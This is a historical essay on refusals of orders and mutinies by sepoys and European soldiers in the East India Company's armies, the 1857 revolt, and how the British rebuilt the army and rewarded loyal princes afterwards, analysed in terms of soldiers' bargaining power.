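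The next refusals were more successful. ibiblio's *The War in Afghanistan*, a later chapter of Kaye's history, describes one by the 6th Madras Cavalry, which reached Jabalpur, in central India, late in 1843. The men had left their families behind because they expected a short posting, but they now learned that it was permanent and paid less than they had thought. They swore to stand by one another and rode wildly about at exercise, shouting a war cry. A letter granting the higher allowances arrived during a parade, and the danger passed. The governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, wanted to disband the regiment, but nobody could think of a safe way to do it, because the men were angry, well mounted and armed with sharp sabres, and no European force was nearby to overawe them.

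The Company annexed Sind, in what is now Pakistan, in August 1843, and chose four Bengal infantry regiments to garrison it. The regiments refused to serve there without the allowances paid during the recent war. Some sepoys also wanted pensions for the heirs of men who died of disease, a sensible request because the province was so unhealthy. The refusals began at Ferozepore, near the border with the independent Sikh kingdom, whose agents offered the sepoys help. A British regiment reportedly said it would not act against them.

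The 64th regiment got as far as Shikarpur, in Sind, because its colonel had promised the men the old allowances without proper authority. When they got 8 rupees instead of the 12 they expected, they refused the money, threw stones and bricks at George Hunter, a general they had always liked, and spent a day and a night on the parade ground beside their piled muskets. After hunger and tiredness had worn them down, Hunter heard one delegate from each company, removed the colonel, and pardoned everyone except the leaders. Courts martial gave 38 men sentences ranging from five years in prison to death.

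The Company still had no garrison for Sind. It tried a Madras regiment, which mutinied at Bombay on the way after Ellenborough cancelled the allowances the Madras government had guaranteed. The men had already received most of their pay in advance and left it with their families, and they were hungry. A further advance ended the mutiny. The Company finally used Bombay troops. In August 1845 Hardinge granted soldiers in Sind a special allowance of 2 rupees, which brought an ordinary sepoy in barracks there to 10½ rupees a month. That was nearer to the 12 the 64th had expected than to the 8 it had refused, but much of the gain presumably went to Bombay sepoys, who had not struck for it.

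The annexation of the Punjab in 1849 led to another pay dispute. Bengal sepoys there had been drawing the Sind rates, and most now lost at least 2 rupees a month. In July two regiments at Rawalpindi refused the reduced pay before their officers persuaded them to accept it. Sir Charles Napier, the commander-in-chief, heard that as many as 24 regiments were disaffected. He did not restore the batta (extra allowance), but in January 1850 he revived an older, more generous rule for compensating soldiers when food prices were high. The next month the 66th regiment tried to seize the fortress of Govindghur, and Napier disbanded the regiment. He had not consulted the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, about the compensation, and the quarrel that followed ended with Napier's resignation.

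The 38th regiment had the easiest case to make because its terms of enlistment didn't require the men to serve overseas. In 1852 the army wanted the regiment for another war in Burma and asked the men to volunteer for the voyage. They declined, but said they would march anywhere by land. Their colonel then made each man explain his refusal, and rumours spread that the army would force them aboard. On 17 March they disobeyed repeated orders to return to their quarters before giving in. Dalhousie took their side, writing that the men "refused nothing we had the right to order them to do", and a court of inquiry blamed the colonel. The regiment went to Dacca instead, where many of its men died of fever.

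### Why the sepoys never won a general rise

The Company sometimes killed the leaders of a refusal and then granted the other sepoys some of what they had asked for, as it did at Vellore and in Sind. Concessions alone would have encouraged the next demand, and punishment alone would soon have led to the same grievance in another regiment. Kaye admitted that he could see no good answer. He thought severity in 1844 would have been a crime because the government had caused the trouble, but that leniency was a blunder because it taught the army that it could dictate its own pay.

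The other cases fit less well. In 1764 the concession came before the executions, and at Barrackpore in 1824 a concession was only offered, and the shooting ended the offer. Nobody died for the refusals at Secunderabad, Jabalpur or Rawalpindi, or in the 38th. Punishment seems to have depended more on whether European troops were present than on how serious the offence was. At Barrackpore, Paget had artillery and used it on men with unloaded muskets, while the cavalry at Jabalpur behaved more violently and got their money.

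Nearly all the concessions were cheap. Withdrawing a hat cost the Company nothing, and the Sind allowance applied to a limited number of men in one province. By contrast, an extra rupee a month in basic pay for the 86,000 men of the regular Bengal infantry would have cost more than a million rupees a year, and no refusal ever raised basic pay. The sepoys were usually trying to recover something they had just lost, so even complete success left them no better off than before the loss.

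Sepoys also refused orders one regiment at a time, or a few at most. When Bengal sepoys would not garrison Sind, the Company could turn to its Madras army and then its Bombay army. Its conquests made sepoys even easier to replace. Each Indian state it defeated left dissatisfied soldiers with one fewer employer, and the fall of the Sikh kingdom put 100,000 trained men out of work at once.

### The officers' own combinations

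British officers also combined against the Company over batta. In 1766 Robert Clive, the governor of Bengal, withdrew the double batta they had been receiving in the field. The officers formed secret committees disguised as Freemasons' lodges and swore to resign together unless he restored it. They raised a large fund, to which the Company's civilian officials contributed. Clive thought he might have to give way if the sepoys followed their officers, or if the Marathas, a powerful confederacy in western and central India, invaded.

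Clive told his subordinates to secure the loyalty of the senior Indian officers. The sepoys stayed obedient and were ready to fire on the British mutineers, so Clive could hold out. Two years earlier, Munro had used European soldiers to break a refusal of orders by sepoys. As long as sepoys and Europeans did not act together, the Company could use either against the other.

The officers did better in the 1790s. They complained that younger men in the king's army outranked them, and in 1796 the Company reorganised its forces to satisfy them. It ranked them with the king's officers by date of commission, improved their pensions and created more posts. Herring adds that they received a small pay rise, and that the directors gave in only when refusing seemed likely to end in disaster. By 1798 the directors regretted even that rise, complaining that it had encouraged luxury and dissipation.

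Most of these officers owed their appointments to a director's patronage, so they probably had friends in London to speak for them, which no sepoy had. Indian officers lost by the settlement, since the additional British officers took over their remaining authority. The British officers could lose too. When the Company cut batta for those stationed near the presidency capitals in the late 1820s, they protested in petitions and newspapers and then accepted the cut.

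### Finding other soldiers

The Barrackpore mutiny convinced some officials that the Bengal army depended too heavily on one kind of recruit. In 1834 the governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, ordered recruiters to stop favouring or excluding any respectable caste or religion. The army's makeup changed slowly because sepoys on leave still chose the recruits. Brahmins and Rajputs made up 66 per cent of the Bengal infantry in 1842 and about 65 per cent in 1851.

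Napier wanted faster results. He admired the Gurkhas, hillmen from Nepal and the neighbouring districts. They fought well, disliked the Bengal sepoys, and cared little about rules of diet. They were also cheap. Men in the existing Gurkha battalions earned only 5½ rupees a month, and one of their commanders told Napier that they were close to starving, so ordinary sepoy's pay was a large rise for them. After disbanding the 66th in 1850, Napier gave its number to a Gurkha battalion. "I resolved to show these Brahmins that they cannot control our enlistment," he told Dalhousie. He hoped eventually to have as many as 40,000 Gurkhas, believing that with 30,000 Europeans they could defeat any combination of Hindus and Muslims.

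Napier later claimed that this substitution of one Gurkha battalion had stopped the mutinies. He was not impartial, and in an infantry of 74 regiments a single battalion served more as a warning than as a replacement. The government went further in November 1850, when it opened the regular infantry to men from the Punjab. The regulations of 1855 limited them to 200 per regiment, including no more than 100 Sikhs.

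At 100 men per regiment, the 74 regiments could have taken 7,400 Sikhs. Sir Henry Lawrence, an artillery officer turned administrator who had been urging wider recruitment since 1844, wrote in 1856 that they had enlisted scarcely 3,000, and that the true number was probably half that. He blamed commanding officers who preferred high-caste men, and the quiet opposition of the sepoys. The Bengal sepoys were still fairly successful at keeping other recruits out of their own regiments, but they could not stop the Company from raising ten regiments of infantry and cavalry in the Punjab for frontier service.

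In July 1856 the new governor-general, Lord Canning, removed for new recruits the protection that the 38th had relied on. Under the General Service Enlistment Order they had to agree to serve wherever the Company sent them, including overseas. Men already in the army kept their old terms, but the sons and nephews they had hoped to bring in would have to enlist on the new ones. Earlier that year the Company had annexed Oudh, and sepoys from there had lost their privileged route for petitions.

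Canning said in March 1857 that he had not heard a murmur against the order, and that the two regiments then showing the worst spirit were enrolling as many recruits each month as before. Lawrence, by then in charge of Oudh, told him on 1 May that the new oath was keeping many men out of the army. Both may have been right about the recruits they had heard of. Lawrence had also asked about the serving soldiers, whose views the recruiting figures did not measure. One of the best captains in the 13th regiment had told him that the old sepoys were frightened because they believed the young men's oaths would bind the whole regiment.

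## The revolt of 1857 as the test of sepoy power

On 10 May 1857, nine days after Lawrence warned Canning about the new oath, Indian troops at Meerut killed some of their officers and made for Delhi, the old Mughal capital. By late June the Company had lost the use of all or part of 52 of the 74 regular infantry regiments in its Bengal army. In the previous ninety years, sepoys had refused orders in only one regiment or a few at a time. The British defeated the revolt even though most of an army was now refusing at once.

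The British had few men of their own nearby. In the Bengal army, Indian soldiers outnumbered Europeans by more than five to one. Counts of European soldiers in all of India range from 35,000 in the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* to 45,522 in a parliamentary return that David cites. Twelve of the nineteen European regiments in the Bengal presidency were in or near the Punjab, which left seven for everything between Meerut and Calcutta. Newly annexed Oudh had only one regiment, and Delhi had none.

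### From the cartridges to the recapture of Delhi

The Company was introducing a new rifle, the Enfield, and a rumour spread that the grease on its paper cartridges came from cows and pigs. Soldiers had to bite the cartridges open, so the grease would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. The 19th infantry mutinied over the cartridges in February, and the Company disbanded it. On 29 March a sepoy of the 34th, Mangal Pandey, attacked his officers near Calcutta, and his comrades refused to restrain him. The Company disbanded his regiment too.

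Early in April the army changed the drill so that men tore the cartridges by hand. At Meerut, 85 troopers of the 3rd Light Cavalry still refused the cartridges and went to prison. On 10 May their comrades broke them out and killed every European they could find. They were in Delhi by the next day, and some rode into the palace of Bahadur Shah, the elderly and largely powerless Mughal emperor, ignoring court etiquette, and demanded his blessing. According to SATHEE's *Rebels and the Raj*, he had no choice but to give it.

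Northern India stayed quiet for two days. When word spread that Delhi had fallen, one garrison after another rose, and the mutinies peaked between 3 and 10 June. At Cawnpore, rebels under Nana Sahib, a dispossessed Maratha prince, besieged a small garrison for three weeks, and hardly any of the defenders survived. At Lucknow, the capital of Oudh, rebels besieged the British in the Residency. The British retook Delhi in September after a week of street fighting. The National Army Museum considers the city's recapture the decisive event of the war. The British recaptured Lucknow the following March, and the fighting was over by 1859.

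### How many mutinied

In David's corps-by-corps appendices on the Bengal forces, at least some men mutinied in 54 of the 74 regular infantry regiments, though in several only a company or two rose. The British disarmed another seventeen before any of their men mutinied. The remaining three included the 66th, the Gurkha battalion to which Napier had given a disbanded regiment's number.

Other counts of the loyal regiments differ, partly because loyalty can be defined in different ways. David also writes that only two of the traditionally recruited regiments kept their arms throughout, and a company of one of those had mutinied. He lists seven as loyal in September 1858, and eleven survived into the rebuilt army. The British had disarmed most of those eleven in 1857 and evidently decided later that they could trust them.

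His figures for individual soldiers, many of them estimates, are clearer:

| Troops | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Bengal infantry | 36,750 | 23,837 | 5,748 |
| Regular Bengal cavalry | 2,242 | 1,499 | 159 |
| Irregular Bengal cavalry | 3,309 | 3,120 | 2,149 |
| Local corps, including Gurkhas and some Sikhs | 2,452 | None listed | 15,075 |
| Contingents of Indian states and other irregular forces | About 26,900 | 1,396 | 17,129 |

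The 26,900 in the last row is the sum of the corps in David's appendix. His text gives 17,129 for both the mutinous and the loyal men, and the mutinous figure looks like a slip. Including the artillery and engineers, the appendix gives a total of about 73,000 mutineers. David thinks around 50,000 fought the British, since many went home to their villages. His estimate may be too low if he worked from the smaller figure in his text.

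Fewer than one in eleven of the regular infantrymen in the table stayed loyal, compared with six out of seven in the local corps, which the army had mostly recruited from other peoples.

### Why British rule survived

The Madras and Bombay armies had about 96,000 Indian soldiers between them, and both mostly stayed loyal. No Madras regiment joined the revolt. Bombay had a handful of mutinies, the worst by the 27th infantry at Kolhapur. But loyal troops were not always enthusiastic. At Nasirabad, south-west of Delhi, the Bombay Lancers had orders to recapture some guns from mutineers. They pretended to charge but veered away at the last moment, leaving their British officers without support, and two of the officers died.

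The Punjab mattered even more, because it was close to Delhi and had many men who had fought for a living. Bengal sepoys had helped the Company destroy the Sikh kingdom there only eight years earlier. The National Army Museum suggests that Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas supported the British partly because they feared a return to Mughal rule and partly because they had little in common with high-caste Hindus from the Ganges plain. The Punjab Irregular Force, a frontier army of about 12,700 men, lost only three Indian officers to the mutiny. Rikhye (2002), in *India*, a compilation of regimental lists, counts 80,000 loyal Punjab troops and 10,000 from Nepal. The Punjab figure must include many new recruits or police, so it is better evidence of how many men were available than of how many were already serving.

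The British also disarmed regiments before they could rise. Two telegraph operators at Delhi sent out fragmentary news of the revolt on 11 May, and it reached Lahore, the capital of the Punjab, the next morning. Spies there reported that four Indian regiments planned to seize the fort on the 15th. On the morning of the 13th the local commander paraded all four in front of a British regiment and its supporting artillery, and took their weapons without a shot. On 22 May the British did the same to five regiments at Peshawar, near the Afghan frontier. The Company lost the use of the regiments it disarmed, but without weapons they could do little for the rebels.

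British blunders made enemies of sepoys who might have stayed loyal. At Benares on 4 June, the British began to disarm the 37th infantry before the European troops were in position. A few men called out that the officers wanted the muskets so that the Europeans could shoot the sepoys down, and the sepoys ran for their weapons. In the confusion, British gunners also opened fire on a regiment of Sikhs. At Cawnpore, most of the 53rd had been unwilling to join the revolt until the general in command, who wrongly believed the regiment had already mutinied, turned his artillery on its lines.

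Most regiments were divided. Men of the 9th Infantry at Etawah, south-east of Agra, killed four mutineers of the 3rd Light Cavalry who were resisting arrest, but mutinied themselves about a week later.

Ships brought in more European troops than the rebels could match. By the end of the war there were 98,000 European soldiers in India, up from about 43,000, and the number of royal regiments had risen from 27 to 76. This made the rebels' defeat very likely in the long run, but it does not explain the first few months, because the British retook Delhi before most of the reinforcements from Britain landed. The British force that camped outside the city in June had only about 5,500 men, and a British spy estimated that it faced some 18,000 mutineers by August.

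### The rebels' commanders and paymasters

Four Mughal princes first commanded the rebel army in Delhi, none of them effectively. On 2 July Bakht Khan arrived with the mutineers from Bareilly. He was a *subedar*, the highest rank an Indian normally held in a company, and had served in the artillery. He brought 400,000 rupees and had already paid his men six months in advance, so the king gave him the command. He could not dislodge the British, and others accused him of negotiating with them. On 23 August a committee of twelve replaced him, with six members chosen by the king and six by the officers.

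Not every rebel force obeyed Delhi. Most of the mutinous regiments headed there. Those from Cawnpore set out too, but an adviser warned Nana Sahib that he would lose his own power if he went with them, so he called them back to besiege the British garrison. Other regiments gathered around a boy king at Lucknow, a landholder in Bihar and several minor princes. Many people in Oudh wanted their own dynasty back more than they wanted a Mughal emperor.

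Scindia, the maharaja of Gwalior, kept perhaps the best of the mutinous troops out of the fight for Delhi. His contingent, which had British officers, mutinied in June and offered to conquer Agra for him. He stalled them for four months with promises and three months' pay. The British agent at his court thought the revolt would have had a completely different character if Scindia had joined it. The agent may have been right, but he had good reason to praise a prince he had been advising. In November Scindia, or someone using his name, wrote to congratulate a rebel ruler on driving out the English.

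The rebel governments promised higher wages than the Company but could not pay them as reliably. A proclamation in Bahadur Shah's name offered sepoys 10 rupees a month, against the Company's 7, and cavalrymen 30. By 28 May his government was offering infantry the old 7 rupees and cavalry only 9. The cavalry demanded the full 30 and settled for a promise of 20. In early September the army said it needed 573,000 rupees a month and threatened to plunder the city. That was about 32 rupees for each mutineer the spy had counted, so it presumably also covered other fighters or arrears. On 2 September each sepoy received one rupee and each cavalryman two.

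The king could not collect land revenue until the countryside was at peace, so his officials had to turn to the merchants. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2016) argues in *The mutiny and the merchants* that commercial people's fears for their property shaped the rebellion as much as landed interests did. Bankers had little reason to lend to an army that was threatening to loot them.

Equipment was another weakness. Roy (2009), in *Science of Siege Warfare in India During the Great Mutiny*, points out that the rebels had no engineering branch and were short of good guns, while the British infantry had better firearms. Several hundred of the Company's engineers had mutinied, but British troops caught and killed some within hours, and the rest never became an organised corps.

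### What the sepoys wanted

Historians seldom dispute the bare facts of 1857, as Joshi observes in *1857; or, Can the Indian ‘Mutiny’ Be Fixed?*, but they disagree about what the facts mean. The important disagreement for bargaining power is over whether the Company could have kept its army by offering better terms.

David thinks it probably could have. He argues that the essential cause was conditions of service in the Bengal army, above all poor pay, blocked promotion and British officers who took little interest in their men. In his view, a loose network of conspirators, many of them Indian officers, used the cartridges to frighten everyone else. His best evidence is how the mutineers behaved afterwards. Many regiments kept their ranks, parades and courts martial, then offered themselves as complete units to an Indian ruler, much as soldiers in northern India had always moved from one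 employer to another. At Faizabad, in Oudh, the band still played at mess every night. In late August, with the British camped outside Delhi, the men of the 3rd infantry petitioned the king because latecomers were on the same seniority list as soldiers who had fought all summer.

The Indian officers had the most to gain from the revolt. A subedar in the Company's infantry earned 67 rupees a month and could never rise to command a regiment. A British major at Faizabad believed that the officers who led the mutiny there hoped to earn between 100 and 400 rupees a month.

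David also finds that sepoys were more likely to stay loyal under a long-serving British commander. At Lucknow, most of the 13th infantry stayed loyal under a major who had been with the regiment for 25 years, while only about 100 men of the 71st stayed loyal under a colonel who had joined it eighteen months before. But sepoys of the 26th at Lahore murdered a major who had spent nearly all of his 28-year career with them. These are examples, not a systematic comparison, and some of the counter-examples considerably weaken the theory.

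Any mutinous army needs wages, officers and a government to serve, whatever made it mutiny. The sepoys' interest in pay after May 1857 is therefore weaker evidence of why they rose than David supposes.

The older and more common view is that the sepoys rose to defend caste and religion. S. N. Sen and R. C. Majumdar, who disagreed about much else, both argued this in histories published for the 1957 centenary. The mutineers themselves spoke of religion. On 18 May sepoys at Peshawar wrote to two nearby regiments that the religion of Hindus and Muslims was "all one", and warned that the men would have to bite the cartridges on the 22nd. David replies that the drill had changed weeks earlier, so the writers knew the warning was false. Even if they did, they wrote it because they expected other sepoys to believe it.

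Neither religion nor low pay alone explains why the Bombay army stayed mostly loyal. It had many high-caste soldiers from the same part of India as Bengal's, and their religion was presumably as dear to them, yet hardly any of them mutinied. But if low pay had been enough to cause a revolt, Bombay and Madras should have had one too. Bengal differed in that men of the same castes and districts filled most of its regular infantry. The historian Eric Stokes's explanation fits this rather well. He argued that for these sepoys, losing caste meant losing the respectability that gave them a near monopoly of military jobs, so their fears for their religion and their livelihood were largely the same.

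A third interpretation is that the sepoys were contenders for power in their own right, no longer in awe of either the Company or the princes. At Lucknow they agreed to crown the boy king only if the army could choose his chief minister, approve its own officers and draw double pay. At Gwalior they sent Scindia daily deputations of officers, accompanied by privates to watch the officers. Mutineers at Cawnpore reportedly offered Nana Sahib a kingdom if he joined them and death if he did not. But very few sepoys tried to rule by themselves. They looked for princes with an inherited claim, possibly because nobody else could have attracted enough support.

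If David is right, the Company could have removed much of the danger fairly cheaply by offering Indian officers better pay and promotion. There were few of them compared with the sepoys, so this would have cost far less than raising everyone's wages. But David also thinks that discipline had become too slack, so in his account concessions alone might have encouraged further demands.

If the sepoys were mainly afraid for their religion, money mattered little. They needed to believe the Company's promise to leave their caste alone. The authorities tried to reassure them in the spring of 1857 and failed completely. The government had changed the terms of enlistment only the year before, and it could offer no guarantee that it would keep its word. If the sepoys instead wanted to govern, no wage would have satisfied them.

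These accounts are probably true of different people. Ambition fits the ringleaders, some of whom were officers with a lot to lose because they were close to drawing a pension. Fear fits the much larger number who followed them, often at the last minute and after hearing that European troops were coming to kill them. Better careers for Indian officers would not have calmed that fear, but they might have left the frightened men with no one to organise them. This is the best argument that the Company could have avoided a general revolt.

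### The dead

Nobody counted the Indian dead. Estimates that include famine and disease run into the hundreds of thousands, and they are little better than guesses. European deaths were in the thousands. At Jhansi, in central India, rebels massacred 57 Christian men, women and children on 8 June.

British reprisals against soldiers are better documented than those against villagers. In July about 600 men of the 26th infantry, already disarmed, fled from Lahore. Some 500 drowned, died fighting police and villagers, or were executed. A month later the disarmed 51st rose at Peshawar while British troops were searching its huts for weapons. The British recaptured more than 700 men and executed them without trial. When they took Delhi, they looted the city and killed many of its people. The suppression was far more savage than anything the Company had done before to regiments that refused orders,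 and by then it had other soldiers to carry it out.

### Indispensable together, replaceable in part

The British could not have held India without Indian soldiers, but the revolt of 1857 never left them without any. On the broadest count, about 275,000 Indians were serving under British officers when the revolt began. The British lost roughly 100,000 of them to mutiny or disarmament. More than half remained, and the British could recruit others in the Punjab.

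The units of the earlier worked bargain make the distinction easier to see. Suppose that the service of all Indian soldiers is worth 100 to the Company, and that it comes from three groups: the Bengal army, the armies of Madras and Bombay, and the men of the Punjab and Nepal. If all three withdraw, the Company loses everything. If only one does, the other two can hold on until ships arrive, and the Company saves, say, 80. What that one group can threaten is then

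$$\text{value with all three groups} - \text{value with the other two} = 100 - 80 = 20.$$

Three groups that bargain separately can each threaten a loss of 20, or 60 in all, although together they supply the whole 100. By the same reasoning, one regiment among the 74 in the Bengal infantry alone could threaten almost no loss unless it was somewhere the Company could not reach quickly.

Collective indispensability is what the Company would lose if every Indian soldier left. Partial indispensability is what it would lose if one group left and the rest stayed, which economists call that group's marginal contribution. Only partial indispensability gives a group bargaining power of its own. To use their collective indispensability, the sepoys of Bengal would have needed an agreement with Madrasis, Sikhs and Gurkhas, several of whom disliked them and all of whom stood to gain if the British replaced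 them.

Replacing soldiers also takes time, and for a while in 1857 the Bengal sepoys were indispensable in some places. Oudh had some 15,000 Indian troops outside Lucknow and no Europeans to police them. Almost all of those troops mutinied within a fortnight, and British rule there stopped. The British lost Delhi for four months. In principle, a group that nobody can replace for four months could demand a great deal to return to work.

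The rebels had made that kind of bargain nearly impossible. According to Ahsanullah Khan, the king's physician, they decided beforehand to kill all the Europeans in every garrison, women and children included. He testified to the British after they had retaken Delhi, so he may have exaggerated the planning. But David sees a practical purpose in the killings, and Sitaram Pandy also wrote in his memoir that the ringleaders wanted to implicate whole regiments. Men who expected the British to hang them anyway had no reason to change sides again. Killing officers and their families therefore helped hold the regiments together, but it also left the sepoys unable to trade an end to the revolt for better terms.

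## How the British rebuilt the army and rewarded loyalty after 1857

The mutineers of 1857 won nothing, but their revolt made the British value loyalty more, and several other groups benefited. British officials wanted an army in which no single group of Indian soldiers would again be so hard to replace. They also wanted Indians with money and followers to have something to lose if British rule fell.

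### The Peel Commission

In July 1858 the British government appointed a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, to plan the Indian army's future under the crown. The commissioners examined 47 witnesses and read the replies to a questionnaire that a colonel had sent to 85 officers and officials in India. In March 1859, according to David, they recommended that:

- India should have about 80,000 European troops, with 50,000 of them in Bengal;
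- for every European in the cavalry and infantry, the Bengal army should have at most two Indians, and the Madras and Bombay armies at most three;
- Europeans should man most of the artillery;
- each regiment should mix men of different castes and nationalities;
- all regular Indian soldiers should enlist for service anywhere;
- Indian officers should rise by efficiency instead of seniority, and their commanders should have more power to punish.

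*The Indian Army Report*, a Spectator article of May 1859, criticised the commissioners for offering opinions without the facts behind them. The writer also thought it absurd to try to govern any people except through its own members. Even with 80,000 Europeans, the writer argued, the British would still need Indian soldiers, though fewer.

| Force | Europeans | Indians | Indians per European |
|---|---|---|---|
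| Bengal army, 1857 | 24,366 | 135,767 | 5.6 |
| All three armies, 1857 | 45,522 | About 232,000 | 5.1 |
| The commission's limit for Bengal | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| The commission's limit for Madras and Bombay together | 30,000 | 90,000 | 3 |
| All India, mid-1860s | About 65,000 | About 140,000 | 2.2 |

The government never kept 80,000 Europeans in India in peacetime, because they were expensive. It raised the proportion of Europeans mainly by employing fewer Indians. The new Bengal army had 44 regular infantry regiments of 712 men, or about 31,300 on paper, compared with 86,000 in the regular infantry before the revolt. David finds that the ratio stayed at around two Indians to one European until 1914. In 1930 a minister told parliament that it was 2.4 to one, but that aircraft and tanks had made any real comparison with 1859 impossible (Hansard 1930).

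The government also abolished the regular Indian artillery, leaving Indians only nine batteries, five of them mountain batteries on the Punjab frontier. The army brigaded one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major station would lack European troops, as Delhi had in 1857. A regiment that refused orders would now usually be within reach of European infantry and guns.

### Regiments that would fire on one another

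The commissioners wanted mixed regiments to break up the network of relatives and caste-fellows that had filled the old Bengal infantry. Sir Hugh Rose, the commander-in-chief, suggested that no caste or sect should make up more than a quarter of a regiment, except among Sikhs and Gurkhas. Sir Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, cared more about differences between regiments. If one mutinied, he wrote in 1861, he wanted "the next so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

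The British compromised in 1862 on how to organize the Bengal regiments. Fifteen of the 44 regiments mixed their men throughout, with no community making up more than half. Sixteen had a different community in each company. Most of the others recruited from particular districts, and four separate Gurkha regiments took only Gurkhas.

Over the next twenty years, commanding officers of the fully mixed regiments reported that men who served together for a long time stopped caring much about differences of race and caste. The government saw a growing risk of combined mutiny and ended the mixed system in 1883. From then on, the Bengal army kept each community in its own company or regiment.

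The British also recruited further north. By 1893 only nine of the 64 Bengal infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus, as most recruits now came from the Punjab, the north-west frontier and Nepal. British officers justified this by claiming that only certain "martial races" made good soldiers, a theory that favoured the peoples who had fought for them in 1857. The high-caste families of Oudh and Bihar lost their near monopoly of military jobs, as they had feared.

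The soldiers received some concessions. Six British officers now ran an infantry regiment, and Indian officers commanded its companies. The highest-paid company commanders earned 100 rupees a month instead of 67. But British officers still held all the senior posts, and ordinary sepoys still earned 7 rupees. The commissioners did not mention religion, which David takes as support for his view that professional grievances caused the revolt. But the government may have thought that Queen Victoria had dealt with religion in her proclamation of 1858.

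Basic pay rose because too few men were enlisting. Prices had gone up, other employers paid better, and by the late 1870s most regiments were short of men. The government raised the sepoy's pay to 9 rupees in 1895 and 11 in 1911. Ninety years of refusals by serving sepoys had not achieved this, and those men had risked a court martial or the loss of a pension, which a peasant did not risk by staying on his farm.

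Indian soldiers mutinied twenty times between 1858 and 1947, with none of the mutinies before 1886 and half during the two world wars. Most were peaceful protests about pay or conditions. David attributes this record to both better terms of service and a larger share of Europeans in the army. Because the government introduced the two changes together, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### The European soldiers' protest

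The Company's own European soldiers numbered about 21,000 by 1859. When the crown took over from the Company, it transferred them to the queen's service without asking. Many argued that they had enlisted with the Company, and that the government should either discharge them or pay them a new bounty for joining the queen. In the spring of 1859 men at Meerut and other stations refused duty.

The European soldiers of the East India Company had a strong moral case for a discharge when they were transferred to the Crown, but a weak legal one. While politicians were still discussing the transfer, Lord Palmerston had said that the men would naturally have the choice. The government's lawyers later advised that the men could not enforce this, and ministers refused. Sir James Outram of the governor-general's council denied that the soldiers had any legal right to a discharge, but thought that much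 of the public found their moral claim almost irresistible. He wrote this in a minute that an MP read to the House of Commons in June 1860, as recorded in Hansard. Stanley's *White mutiny* connects the protest with ideas about rights, and experience of work, that the men had brought from Britain.

The authorities gave way and offered discharges, and about 10,000 men took them. In August 1860 Wood told the Commons, according to Hansard, that those who stayed had received an allowance of two years' service. No sepoys who refused orders had ever won terms this good. The British soldiers won them because the rebellion was hardly over, the government could not easily use other British troops who sympathised with them, and they could go home and find other work.

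The protest also gave ministers a reason to abolish the force. The Spectator pointed out in June 1860 that the minister bringing in a bill to have no local European troops had recently carried an act for 30,000 of them. Outram thought it illogical to blame the men's conduct on their being a local force, since any regiment treated like that would have protested. Parliament passed the bill anyway, and the remaining men joined the queen's army. When trouble continued in one of their regiments later that year, the army shot a private, William Johnson, and disbanded the regiment. Individual soldiers benefited from the protest, but afterwards there was no separate European force that could repeat it.

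### What the queen promised the princes

On 1 November 1858 the British published Queen Victoria's proclamation to the princes and people of India. She offered pardon to rebels who went home by 1 January, except those convicted of taking a direct part in murdering British subjects. She promised leaders of the revolt, and people who had knowingly sheltered murderers, only that their lives would be spared. The offer was an important change because many mutineers in 1857 had expected the British to hang them even if they surrendered.

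Victoria also promised to leave religion alone and to admit Indians to public office "so far as may be". The qualification mattered, since the army gave Indians no commissions equal to those of British officers until the end of the First World War. She was more definite with the princes, promising to keep the Company's treaties and respect their rights, and saying that she wanted no more territory.

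Before the revolt, the Company had annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons. By this and other means, the governor-general Lord Dalhousie had added four kingdoms and five provinces in eight years, according to *The Golden Bull of India*, a February 1861 article in The Spectator. During the revolt, the surviving states acted as "breakwaters". If Gwalior and Hyderabad had joined the rebels, the fighting might have spread across western and southern India.

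In April 1860 Canning proposed letting Hindu princes adopt heirs and recognising any succession valid under Muslim law. The government in London agreed that July, and Canning issued well over a hundred of these guarantees. He kept the power to confiscate a state for rebellion and to take over its government temporarily for serious misrule.

The promise to the princes also suited the British. Under Dalhousie, even a loyal ruler could expect to lose his state if he had no son. Now his family kept it as long as he stayed loyal, so he had far more to lose by joining another revolt. The British would go on needing the princes' help, which gave them a reason to keep the bargain long after they had pacified northern India.

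The British largely stopped annexing princely states. Mysore was the best test, because the British had been running it since 1831 and its elderly maharaja had no son. He adopted one in 1865, and British officials argued about whether to recognise the boy as heir. *Remarks on the Mysore Blue Book*, an 1866 pamphlet by Evans Bell, a retired officer who opposed annexation, opens with a speech by Lord Cranborne, the new secretary of state for India. Cranborne said that the princes had earned their rights by their loyal support in the mutiny, and called them the "most useful auxiliaries" of British rule. The government accepted the heir in 1867 and returned the administration of Mysore to him in 1881.

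Rulers were less secure than their states. In 1875 the British deposed the ruler of Baroda for misgovernment and put an adopted boy in his place. In 1891, after soldiers in Manipur killed several British officers, the British hanged the prince who had led the resistance and again installed a child. Dalhousie would probably have annexed both states. The Spectator had predicted in 1861 that annexations would now be "not of lands but powers", and this was roughly right. British residents, the officials posted at princely courts, interfered in taxes, justice and the education of heirs. After 1909 the government interfered rather less, because it wanted the princes as allies against growing nationalism in British India.

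The promise also did not protect anyone outside the group whose loyalty the British wanted. The British took the border lowlands of Bhutan in 1865 and all of Upper Burma in 1886, although Victoria had said she wanted no more territory. Neither place had princes who could have helped or hurt the British in 1857.

The guarantees lasted ninety years, a long time for promises of this kind, but Britain kept them only while it needed the princes. In 1947 it declared that its treaties with them would end with its rule, and it did not try to enforce their claims against the new governments. The states merged into India or Pakistan, and their rulers got pensions, which India abolished in 1971.

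### Paying with other people's land

The three Sikh states of Patiala, Jind and Nabha kept the road to Delhi open for the British in 1857 and sent troops to the siege. In *An historical sketch of the native states of India* (1875), George Malleson wrote that it was hardly possible to exaggerate the Maharaja of Patiala's service. The British hanged the Nawab of Jhajjar, a Muslim ruler near Delhi, for supporting the rebels, and divided much of his territory and that of a neighbour among the three Sikh rulers. They also let the three adopt heirs and pass death sentences. Learn Punjabi's encyclopedia of Sikhism says this settled their relations with Britain for the next century, though the actual period was about ninety years.

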